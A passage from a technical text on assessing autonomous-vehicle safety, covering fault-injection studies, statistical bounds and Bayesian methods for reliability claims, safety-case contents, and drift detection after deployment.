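The same group then built DriveFI to find the rare faults that compromise safety. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of it on the driving systems NVIDIA DriveAV and Baidu Apollo 3.0. Both versions are old now, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of how much the timing of an injected fault matters.

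#### Safety potential

DriveFI measures how much room the car has left:

safety potential = safe distance − stopping distance

The safe distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. In practice, this is the distance to the nearest object in its path, or to the lane boundary for sideways movement. The stopping distance is how far the car travels before stopping when it brakes as hard as is comfortable. The car is in a safe state when the safety potential is positive both along the road and across it.

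Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is 13.9² / (2 × 4) = 24.1 metres. A throttle fault lasting one control step of 0.13 seconds adds 0.4 metres per second and lengthens the stopping distance to 25.5 metres. Leaving aside the distance covered during that step, the effect depends on where the pedestrian is:

| Distance to pedestrian | Safety potential without fault | Safety potential with fault |
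|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15.9 m | 14.5 m |
| 25 m | 0.9 m | −0.5 m |

A negative value marks a moment worth simulating, although the car may still avoid a collision by braking harder than is comfortable.

#### How the Bayesian network chooses faults

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with a probability distribution for each variable. DriveFI's network follows the data through the driving software, from perception and planning to the throttle, brake and steering, over three consecutive time steps. The team fitted it to simulated drives with and without random faults. The search then works as follows:

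1. DriveFI runs a drive without faults and records every variable in every frame.
2. For each frame, it considers 41 fault types, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or making an obstacle disappear.
3. It fixes the corrupted variable at the wrong value, cuts the arrows leading into it, and calculates the car's most likely speed and direction one step later.
4. From these, it calculates the new safety potential. If the value was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it, the fault goes on a list.
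5. It simulates only the faults on the list.

#### Random and targeted injection

About 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks caused no safety violation. The team counted a violation if the car came within 1 metre of the obstacle ahead or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. In 2,400 of the runs, they flipped bits in the GPU running NVIDIA's system. Of these flips, 1.9% silently changed a driving command, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% crashed or hung the software, and the team assumed a backup system would handle these failures.

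The targeted search on Apollo selected 561 faults in under four hours. In simulation, 460 of them proved hazardous, and 95% of those hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The simulations took another 54 hours, which the advertised speed-up of 3,690 times does not include.

The hazardous faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 camera frames. One of the three drives had no vehicle near the car in its own lane, and the search found no critical frames there. Another had 21 critical frames, at the moments when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. The third had 47, some in bends with no vehicle ahead. The selected faults often corrupted the throttle (24%) or the obstacle type after sensor fusion (15%), but never the camera's own object classification. This fits the idea that fusion hides errors in a single sensor.

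The comparison with random injection is imperfect because many of the 5,000 random injections used milder faults or ran on the other driving system. With 41 fault types and 7,200 frames, there were 295,200 possible faults, and the 460 hazardous ones are 0.16% of them. An even sample of 5,000 from these faults should have included about eight hazardous ones, so the milder faults and different system partly explain why the random injections produced none. Nobody simulated all 295,200 faults, so the number of hazards that the search missed is unknown.

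Longer faults were more dangerous even without a targeted search. Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, about four seconds. NVIDIA's system made up for the extra speed in one drive by braking afterwards, but in another drive Apollo had too little room left to stop.

### When the fault outlasts the moment

In DriveFI's main test, a fault lasted one frame, so it could cause harm only if it occurred exactly at a dangerous moment. A flipped bit in a stored weight persists, so it is still there when such a moment comes.

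Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in the CARLA driving simulator. They flipped two bits in the weights of its neural network and left them flipped for the rest of a one-minute drive. They chose the bits either at random or by searching for those that most distorted the planned path. They flipped them either at a random moment or when the car was close to another car or to the edge of its lane.

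| Bits | Moment | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched | Dangerous | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing when to inject the fault added little, probably mainly because the corrupted weights stayed in place. The "random" moments also all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already moving fast and closing in. In DriveFI, by contrast, 99% of the frames were harmless.

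The searched bits represent an attack or a worst case, not an average accident. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates their advantage over random bits, because the random tests flipped only sign bits, while the search mostly chose exponent and sign bits.

The risk of a collision also depends on which object the software gets wrong. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) fed false perceptions to a simulated car as it crossed a junction with five cars coming from the side. Hiding or inventing the first car multiplied the odds of a collision by six. Doing the same with the third car cut the odds to a quarter, probably because of how the traffic happened to be spaced. Delaying the perception data by 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them.

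They also recommend recording the smallest distance to another car, since collision counts leave out near misses. This is sensible, but their own distance figures are hard to believe. In the runs testing lasting false perceptions, each run had an 18% chance, on average, of receiving one. Yet the car came an average of 1.73 metres closer to other cars in these runs than in the normal runs. If only the affected 18% had changed, the car would have had to come about 9.5 metres closer in each of them, which is more than the normal distance of 8.6 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures seem more reliable, because collisions were no more frequent than normal when false perceptions were rare.

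### Running the real computer

A simulation on a desktop computer can miss delays and software crashes that occur only on the car's hardware. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the driving software on the car's computer and simulates only the world around it.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present a platform of this kind in *ADDT*. A workstation runs the CARLA simulator and sends camera images over a network cable to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The Jetson processes ten images a second from each camera and returns 100 driving commands a second. The driving software has a perception network, a small planning network and a conventional controller. Testers can delay images, misalign the cameras, or flip bits in the registers of the CPU and GPU.

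The table shows the share of drives that the car completed successfully when the platform dropped some of the camera frames.

| Manoeuvre | 1% dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The same fault was almost harmless when the car was following another vehicle, but it ended nearly half of the overtaking attempts. A car that is following can keep doing what it did a moment ago, but to overtake, it needs recent positions for several vehicles and has to act on them in time.

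An average drop rate does not describe a fault completely. If the platform drops each frame independently with a probability of 10%, three in a row go missing only about once every 100 seconds. A loose cable could lose ten frames in a row and then work for nine seconds. That is also a 10% loss, but it leaves the car without images for one second. Evaluators should test such bursts separately.

#### Perception, planning and control

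Bit flips did the most harm in the control software, less in planning and the least in perception. Nothing after the controller can correct a wrong command, whereas several later steps can compensate for a perception error. Overtaking was more sensitive to planning faults, and sharp bends to control faults.

This ranking measures harm per fault, but risk also depends on how often faults occur. Perception does most of the computing, so it probably receives most of the random faults. Suppose 98% of faults strike perception and 2% of those end the drive, while 1% strike control and 30% of those do. Perception then accounts for 1.96 failed drives per 100 faults and control for only 0.3. Control may still be the better component to protect first, because running such a small program twice takes little extra computation.

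The tests also relied on bit flips in registers. The ranking might change under a more realistic fault model, since single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*.

#### Generating the tests

Writing these scenarios by hand is slow. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, trained a language model to write them. The model receives a normal driving scenario, written as a short program, and a description of the fault, including when it starts and how severe it is. It returns a modified program that the simulator can run.

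For the three-part driving system, an untrained model produced a program that compiled and ran to the end in about 55% of cases, and the trained model did so in about 89%. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing one fault type takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types would take 203 hours instead of 440, including 200 hours for the runs themselves in both cases. The estimate excludes the work of building the 600 training examples.

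The generated tests reproduced ADDT's main pattern. With 10% of frames dropped, the car completed 62% of overtaking drives and 92% of following drives. These tests don't independently confirm ADDT's results, because the team corrected the training examples until they resembled hand-made ADDT runs. The team also revised examples whose fault had no visible effect on safety, sometimes by making the fault more severe or changing when it started. A model trained on such examples is useful for finding weaknesses, but its tests tend to contain more harmful faults than a random sample.

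### From a success rate to a failure rate

The 55% success rate for overtaking applies only when the camera is already losing a tenth of its frames, so it does not mean that 45% of overtaking manoeuvres on the road will fail. To estimate a failure rate in use, the evaluator also needs to know how often that fault occurs, how long it lasts and how often the car overtakes.

How long an error lasts can greatly change its chance of causing harm. Suppose a wrong detection is harmful only in short moments that come about once every five minutes and make up 1% of driving time. An error lasting one frame then has about a 1% chance of being harmful. An error lasting half an hour spans about six such moments, so it is almost certain to be harmful. Transient and permanent faults therefore need separate entries in the FIT budget.

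Testers usually choose the size of the injected error. DriveFI set some outputs to their extremes but only doubled or halved values such as speed and position, because the driving software might have detected larger changes as errors. A moderate error can therefore be more dangerous than an extreme one, and a campaign that uses only extreme values may miss it.

Another limit is that the driving systems are simple. ADDT's planner is a small network, and the controller in the junction study does little more than look for a gap in traffic. A commercial car may have better tracking and more sensors, but also more software in which a fault can spread. These tests can't show how a particular car would behave unless they run that car's own software.

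### Choosing scenarios

An evaluator can't drive every road with every fault, so the choice of scenarios largely determines what the test will find.

1. **Look for moments with little room.** Zhao and colleagues use simple rules: the car is approaching the vehicle ahead and is less than about 2.5 seconds behind it, or it is moving fast near the edge of its lane. DriveFI's results add the first sighting of a pedestrian, the start of braking, and bends with no vehicle to follow.
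2. **Run each scenario without faults.** Jha and colleagues did this 50 times per scenario. The runs show how much the result varies by itself and how the safety potential changes over time. A scenario in which the healthy car often fails needs a separate investigation.
3. **Take the errors from component tests.** If bit flips made the detector lose a pedestrian for 1, 5 or 30 frames, the evaluator should inject gaps of those lengths. The errors should include small, lasting ones, such as a box that is always slightly too far away.
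4. **Keep two sets of runs.** A targeted set looks for the worst combinations of fault and moment. A random set, drawn according to the operational profile, estimates how often a fault is harmful. Mixing the two would make the estimate too high.
5. **Repeat the important runs on the real computer.** This matters most for delays, crashes and the switch to a fallback.
6. **Record more than collisions.** The smallest safety potential shows near misses, and the time from fault to violation shows how quickly a monitor has to react.

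### When component tests are enough

Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, and the evaluator can sometimes skip them by assuming that every hardware error that alters the detections is dangerous. Suppose the accelerator has a raw error rate of 1,000 FIT and is allowed at most 1 FIT of dangerous failures. If only 0.05% of the errors alter the detections, the dangerous failure rate is at most 0.5 FIT, which is within the limit however the rest of the car reacts.

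If 5% of the errors alter the detections, these alterations total 50 FIT, and the evaluator has to show that at most 2% of them are dangerous. With the 99% bound used for rare failures, this takes about 230 independent random runs without a dangerous outcome. Yuan and Kurdahi assume that setting up and running a test takes 12 minutes, so the runs would take 46 hours. A team could do this in a week, whereas reducing the detector's own failure rate fifty-fold might take far longer.

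The worst-case assumption is safe only if the component test counts every error that could cause harm. A test that accepts any box with enough overlap, for example, would miss a small but lasting error in distance. Closed-loop tests are therefore still necessary in these cases:

- The error lasts for many frames, or each command affects the next input, as in steering.
- The fault changes when results arrive as well as what they contain.
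- The safety argument relies on another part, such as radar, tracking or a fallback controller, to correct the error.

It also helps to check whether the component measure predicts harm. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists the prediction error under each camera or LiDAR disturbance alongside how the drive failed. If the disturbances with the largest prediction errors do not also cause the worst drives, the evaluator needs a better component measure or has to keep testing the whole car.

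## Turning test results into a reliability claim

The tests described so far give the pedestrian detector's miss rates in rain and at night, raw fault rates, the share of faults that alter the detections, and the share of those alterations that endanger somebody. A reliability claim combines these numbers into one failure rate with a stated confidence. Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions behind the calculation, since the arithmetic itself is short.

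### No failures in n trials

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/n, which comes from setting (1 − p)^n to 5%. The 4.6/n bound used for fault injection comes from setting it to 1%. After 3,000 encounters with pedestrians and no miss, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000.

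The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

For a rate per hour, n is the number of hours instead of trials. A claim of 10^(−8) dangerous failures per hour needs 3 / 10^(−8), or 300 million, failure-free hours. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take 34 years to reach that total. Even if the true failure rate is ten times lower than claimed, the test has a 26% chance of at least one failure. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, so the test would have to continue to about 470 million hours. Nobody can run a test this long before a car goes on sale, so the evaluator has to build the claim from parts.

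### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

The failure probability in use is a sum over situations:

failure probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

Here *w* is the share of encounters that happen in a given situation, and *p* is the detector's failure probability in that situation. The shares together form the operational profile. Suppose the detector fails in one encounter in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night.

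| Share of encounters at night | Contribution of day | Contribution of night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 10^(−5) | 5 × 10^(−5) | 5.95 × 10^(−5) |
| 25% | 0.75 × 10^(−5) | 25 × 10^(−5) | 25.75 × 10^(−5) |

When the night share rises from 5% to 25%, failures become 4.3 times as frequent, even though the network's weights do not change.

A pooled test result hides this risk. Suppose the test cars record 50,000 encounters without a miss, 5% of them at night. The pooled bound is 6 × 10^(−5), but the 2,500 night encounters only support a bound of 1.2 × 10^(−3). If 25% of encounters in service happen at night, night driving alone could contribute 3 × 10^(−4), five times the pooled bound.

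Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how much pooling can hide. They ran the detector YOLOv12 on driving images from BDD100K and counted how many of the labelled people it found. It found 65% of all 24,650 people, 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. A sample of 22 is tiny, but even so the 95% range runs from roughly 10% to 45%, well below the pooled figure. (The range treats the 22 people as independent, and some of them may have stood together in one image.)

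Splitting the data this way depends on labeling the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, the estimate for fog quickly became too optimistic. With their counts, mislabeling just 1% of the 4,242 people seen on clear days as "fog at dawn" raises the share found in fog from 23% to about 50%.

### Adding hardware and converting the units

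Hardware faults add a second term, a fault rate multiplied by the probability that a fault becomes dangerous:

dangerous failures per hour = D × c × (w₁p₁ + … + w_k p_k) + (h₁q₁ + … + h_m q_m)

*D* is the number of encounters per hour, and *c* is the share of missed encounters that end in danger. For each type of hardware fault, *h* is the number of new faults per hour and *q* is the probability that a given fault becomes dangerous.

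Suppose the car meets ten pedestrians an hour and one miss in 1,000 leads to danger. With 5% of encounters at night, the first term is 10 × 0.001 × 5.95 × 10^(−5), or 595 FIT. The accelerator in the earlier hardware budget adds 5 FIT, making the total 600 FIT. With 25% of encounters at night, the total is 2,580 FIT. Doubling the hardware rate would raise either total by less than 1%.

The evaluator has to use the same unit throughout. Multiplying a failure rate per decision by the number of decisions per hour gives a rate per hour. At 30 frames a second the detector makes 108,000 decisions an hour, so 10^(−8) failures per hour is about 9 × 10^(−14) per frame. The per-frame rate is of little use for missed pedestrians, because many frames of the same person count as only one encounter. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their examples lack a calibrated link between failures per decision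 and the safety of the whole vehicle.

Calculating the shares takes the same care. If a quarter of driving hours are at night but the car meets three times as many pedestrians per hour by day, only 10% of pedestrian encounters are at night.

A rate per frame works well enough for transient faults, but it counts a permanent fault only in the frame where it begins, even though the fault may corrupt every later frame. For permanent faults, the evaluator should therefore keep the hourly rate of new faults and let *q* cover the whole time until the car is repaired. *q* also has to be an average over the operational profile, because the same fault can do more harm on dark or snowy images.

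Adding two upper bounds weakens the confidence. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. To claim 95% confidence for the sum, the evaluator can calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises it from 3/n to 3.7/n.

### Dividing the inputs into very small cells

"Night" is a broad situation, and the detector may do well on a lit street and badly on an unlit one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use the same sum with situations so small that each should have a single correct answer:

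1. They measure how close two examples with different labels come to each other, and make the cells smaller than that distance allows.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. To do this they place a smooth bump on every recorded input and add the bumps up, a method called kernel density estimation.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and record the share that the network gets wrong. This measures local robustness, meaning how well the answer withstands small changes to the input. They compare with the correct label, because a network that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust and useless.
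4. They multiply each cell's error share by its frequency and add the products.

In the main example, a network classifies points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error across cells is 0.30%, but the weighted error is 0.49%, because the network's mistakes tend to lie near the boundary between the classes, which runs through the part of the square where inputs are most frequent.

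Zhao and colleagues may be overconfident in this result. They report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above their estimate of 0.4891%, but their formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate, which gives a bound near 0.9% with the variance they publish. The ordinary test error is higher still, at 1.8%, although it should estimate the same quantity if the test set represents actual use. They attribute this difference to the network's robustness. Another likely cause is how they label cells that contain no recorded data. They take the network's own majority answer as the correct label, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong is counted as having no errors.

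The method is harder to apply to images. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, compared with two for a square, and dividing each into 250 steps gives more than 10^1,800 cells. The team therefore compressed each digit to 8 numbers and tested only the 170,000 most frequent cells, which takes about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds per cell. For small colour photographs, they used 16 numbers and 23,000 cells. The estimated error was 3.7% for the digits, against a test error of 2.4%, and 23% for the photographs, against a test error of 8.5%. The team gave no confidence bounds for either estimate.

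Testing only the frequent cells also limits the reliability that anybody can claim. If those cells cover 99% of actual use and the evaluator cautiously assumes that the network fails everywhere else, the estimated failure probability cannot be below 1%. The team also generates random inputs on the assumption that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, whereas real images vary through light and movement. For a pedestrian detector, the model is a good way to organise evidence, but it is far from supporting a claim of 10^(−8).

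### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors often have reasons to trust a system besides the test results, such as the record of similar systems, and Bayesian inference can include them. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the test results. When failures are few, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks a distribution for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports.

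Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence justifies, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this value". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the claim the least support.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of about 1.09 × 10^(−8) fatalities per mile in 2013. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the automated car is 100 times better, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as good as human drivers. The worst prior puts 90% of its weight on exactly 1.09 × 10^(−10) and the other 10% just above 1.09 × 10^(−8), where a car that misses the target is most likely to have driven without a death. After *n* miles without a fatality,

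confidence = 0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b)

where a = e^(−1.09 × 10^(−10) × n) and b = e^(−1.09 × 10^(−8) × n) are the chances of such a record at each rate. This reaches 95% at 69 million miles. The 3/n rule requires 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence instead of 90%, the answer is 476 million.

The initial 90% therefore matters as much as the driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. The figure seems reasonable for an emergency brake triggered by radar, but it would be much harder to defend for a neural network in weather that its data did not include.

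With this prior, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claimed failure rate below 1.09 × 10^(−10), because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower one. The method is also very sensitive to failures. To support a claim of 4.12 × 10^(−9) after one fatality, it requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard analysis that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand.

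Zhao and colleagues warn that the most conservative prior for one question, such as "is the rate below this limit?", can give optimistic answers to another, such as "what is the expected rate?". Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also show that conservative analysis can require far more testing. For 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 requests, the standard analysis needs 4,602 successes in a row. Their conservative analysis needs about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on how the assessor states the prior belief.

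### Logs that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 warning about logs that merge false positives and false negatives applies even to conservative Bayesian inference. In their calculation for a safety monitor, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the total failure probability per decision is at most 1.09 × 10^(−10), and wants 95% confidence in an upper limit.

The log's level of detail makes no difference until the monitor fails. After the first failure, it affects how many further clean decisions are needed to restore the lost confidence. If that failure comes after about 9 × 10^11 clean decisions, an analysis that uses the failure type requires about 10^13 more, while one that uses only the failure count requires about a thousandth of that. These targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from ASIL D.

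An invented example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a good detector fails once in a million decisions, nearly always by reporting an object that isn't there, and misses a pedestrian only once in a billion. A bad detector misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 decisions. The bad detector is about 100 times as likely as the good one to produce a log entry of just "one failure", but 100,000 times as likely to produce an entry of "one missed pedestrian". Leaving out the failure type therefore makes the good detector seem a far more plausible source of the failure than it is.

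In the calculation above, the assessor also had evidence that neither type of failure could be rarer than 10^(−15). Without a lower limit for each type, a single failure permanently destroys the confidence, because a reliable monitor might never make that kind of mistake.

If an old log doesn't record failure types, the assessor can still get a safe answer by repeating the typed analysis for every possible split and keeping the lowest confidence. With two failures, the possible splits are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. For a new log, recording the type from the start takes far less work.

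### When the trials are not independent

Every bound so far treats trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop this assumption by adding one number, λ, the probability that a failure follows directly after another failure. The chance of *n* clean trials becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

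With independent trials, λ equals *p* and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. For small *p* and a long test, the 95% bound is about 3 / ((1 − λ)n). If the detector's failures come in runs of 100 frames on average, λ is 0.99 and the bound is 300/n, a hundred times weaker than the 3/n bound for independent frames. If λ = 1, the chance of a clean test is 1 − p however long the test lasts, so a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would pass a test of any length 99.99% of the time.

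An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao calculate the worst case for an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the outcomes are positively correlated. As clean trials accumulate, confidence rises at first but then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record is eventually better explained by repetitive tests than by a good system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related result: an assessor can end up less confident in a system that has never failed than in one that has. These calculations are deliberately pessimistic, but they are a good reason to prefer 1,000 short drives in different places to one long drive on the same dry motorway.

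Permanent faults break independence in another way, because they concentrate failures in a few cars. Suppose 1,000 test cars together complete 300 million hours without a failure, and one chip in 1,000 is defective, as in the data-centre reports. There is a 37% chance that none of the test cars has a defective chip, in which case the 300 million hours provide no evidence about such chips. For this kind of fault, each car counts as one trial, so 1,000 cars give a 95% upper bound of 3/1,000 on the share of defective cars. A fleet of one million could therefore contain up to 3,000 of them.

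### When the conditions change

The sum over situations also assumes that the shares and failure probabilities stay as they were during the test, but drift can change both. The night example changed only the shares, so an evaluator can correct for it by recalculating the sum. If people start wearing clothes the detector has never seen, the failure probabilities change too, and only new labelled data can correct those. A permanent fault has a similar effect on one car, because every failure probability measured on healthy hardware may now be wrong for it.

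Evidence gathered before a change in operating conditions can still support a reliability claim. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability per scenario is below 10^(−4) in each season and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones in supporting a claim of 10^(−3). With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds very little.

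This argument depends heavily on the belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, and drift can easily undermine that belief. For example, an assessor could not rely on it when a car moves from summer to winter. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two cities in their road-mileage study. After 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city, an assessor who is certain that the second is no more dangerous needs no further miles there. An assessor who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than the first city needed. The second city can need more miles because the assessor had a strong prior belief about safety in the first city, but for the second had only the comparison between the two.

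### What the safety case should state

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds one from claims, arguments and evidence. The claim "the car is acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the paper replaces it with "the car meets all its safety requirements". This substitution needs a separate argument that the requirements are complete and strict enough.

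Dong and colleagues set a failure limit for the neural component by first searching for hazards and then drawing a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into an accident. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian only if the detector and the radar both miss the person. If the limit for both missing is one in ten million encounters and the radar misses one in 1,000, the detector can miss at most one in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the two miss people independently, so the safety case also needs evidence of independence.

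The table lists what the case for the pedestrian detector should contain, with illustrative entries.

| Statement | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres in fewer than nine frames out of ten |
| The exact component | Weights, number format, thresholds, camera, chip and software version |
| The operational profile and its source | 5% of encounters at night, from last year's fleet logs, with the result recalculated for 25% |
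| Results for each situation | No failures in 2,500 night encounters, so at most 1.2 × 10^(−3) |
| Types of failure | Missed and invented objects, counted separately |
| Hardware term | Raw fault rate, fault models and share of dangerous faults, with permanent faults listed separately |
| Conversion to hours | Ten encounters an hour, and one miss in 1,000 dangerous |
| The unit treated as independent | Encounters for missed pedestrians, cars for defective chips |
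| Prior beliefs and their basis | 90% confidence from verification of the radar brake, with the result for 10% alongside |
| What ends the claim | New weights, a new camera, a permanent fault, or a night share above 25% |

If the evidence supports 10^(−5) and the requirement is 10^(−8), the safety case should give both numbers. The engineers can then lower the car's speed at night, add a sensor or exclude snow from the operational design domain, and each measure needs its own evidence.

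## Detecting drift and failing hardware after deployment

In the example safety case, the reliability claim no longer holds if a permanent fault develops or if more than 25% of encounters happen at night. The carmaker has to detect these changes in cars customers are already driving, where nobody labels the images. If the cars report 8% fewer pedestrians than last month, there may be fewer people on the streets, or the detector may be missing more of them than before.

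The monitors described earlier check one image at a time. A drift test compares batches of images, so it reacts more slowly but can detect a change too small to see in any single image.

### Setting up a drift test

1. **Choose a reference window.** This is the batch of data that represents normal conditions, ideally the data behind the reliability claim.
2. **Choose what to compare.** An image contains millions of numbers, so software first reduces it to a few, such as its brightness, the network's intermediate features or the confidence scores.
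3. **Set an alarm threshold.** The team runs the test on periods when nothing changed and counts the false alarms.
4. **Investigate each alarm.** The team finds out what has changed and whether the detector has got worse.

The reference window determines which changes the test can find. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared 30-day blocks of X-rays with a 30-day gap between them. A moving reference like this can miss slow drift. If the share of night encounters rises by one percentage point a month, it goes from 5% to 25% in 20 months, but the two blocks never differ by more than about two points. A fixed reference would reveal the rise but would also raise an alarm every winter, so the team should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

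To detect drift, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several ways of reducing images to fewer numbers, using small pictures of digits and everyday objects. Comparing the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall. But every reduction can hide some changes. For example, a test of average brightness would not detect that people had started wearing rain capes.

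### Three statistical tests

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** compares the distribution of one quantity, such as the confidence score, in the reference and current data. For every value *z*, it computes the share of reference scores and the share of current scores that are at most *z*. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares.

Suppose the carmaker compares 200 reference scores with 200 from this week, and the largest gap is at 0.8.

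| Score is at most | Reference | This week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 14% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 30% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 74% | 0.14 |

For two large samples of *n* scores each, chance alone produces a gap above 1.36 × √(2/n) about 5% of the time. With *n* = 200, this threshold is 0.136, so a gap of 0.18 raises an alarm. The calculation assumes independent scores, so the 200 scores should come from 200 different drives.

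**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares many numbers at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two images *a* and *b*, usually e^(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the current batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

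If the three averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. To find out whether this is unusual, the software shuffles all the images into two random batches and recalculates MMD², doing this 999 times in total. If four shuffles give 0.18 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%.

A **classifier two-sample test** trains a second network to tell reference images from current ones. The team trains it on half of each batch and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. If it correctly sorts 116 of 200 held-out images, the batches probably differ, because guessing would get at least 116 right only about 1.4% of the time.

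This test also helps with the investigation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the second network most confidently assigns to the current batch, then checking how well the original network handles them. Its accuracy on these images serves as a warning, not an estimate of its overall accuracy, because they are the most unusual ones.

#### Correcting for repeated tests

A carmaker that tests ten features every week runs 520 tests a year. At a 5% significance level, it should expect 26 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Correcting for the ten tests in a week lowers the significance level to 0.5% and raises the threshold for *D* in the example from 0.136 to 0.173, so the gap of 0.18 still raises an alarm. Correcting for all 520 tests raises the threshold to 0.223, and the same gap no longer raises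 an alarm.

The correction is conservative because it makes no assumption about how the tests are related. More data can recover the lost sensitivity, but a large fleet can produce so much data that the test becomes too sensitive. With a million independent scores in each batch, the uncorrected threshold is 0.0019, so a shift far too small to matter would raise an alarm. Operators of a large fleet should therefore set a minimum gap worth investigating instead of relying on statistical significance.

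### What drift alarms meant for chest X-rays

Medical imaging has the best-documented experiments. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group from 2016 to 2020, and a classifier that detects 14 findings. They replayed the records in chronological order, as if monitoring had been running at the time. They ran the MMD test on the classifier's outputs and on a summary of each image produced by a separate network.

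When the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, the classifier's average AUC barely changed, but the drift test raised an alarm after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift.

The stable AUC doesn't show that the change was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUC could not measure how well the classifier coped with the new disease. The reference labels also came from a program that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the same drift could affect that program. Averaging across findings can also hide changes. In artificial tests that changed the mix of hospitals, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

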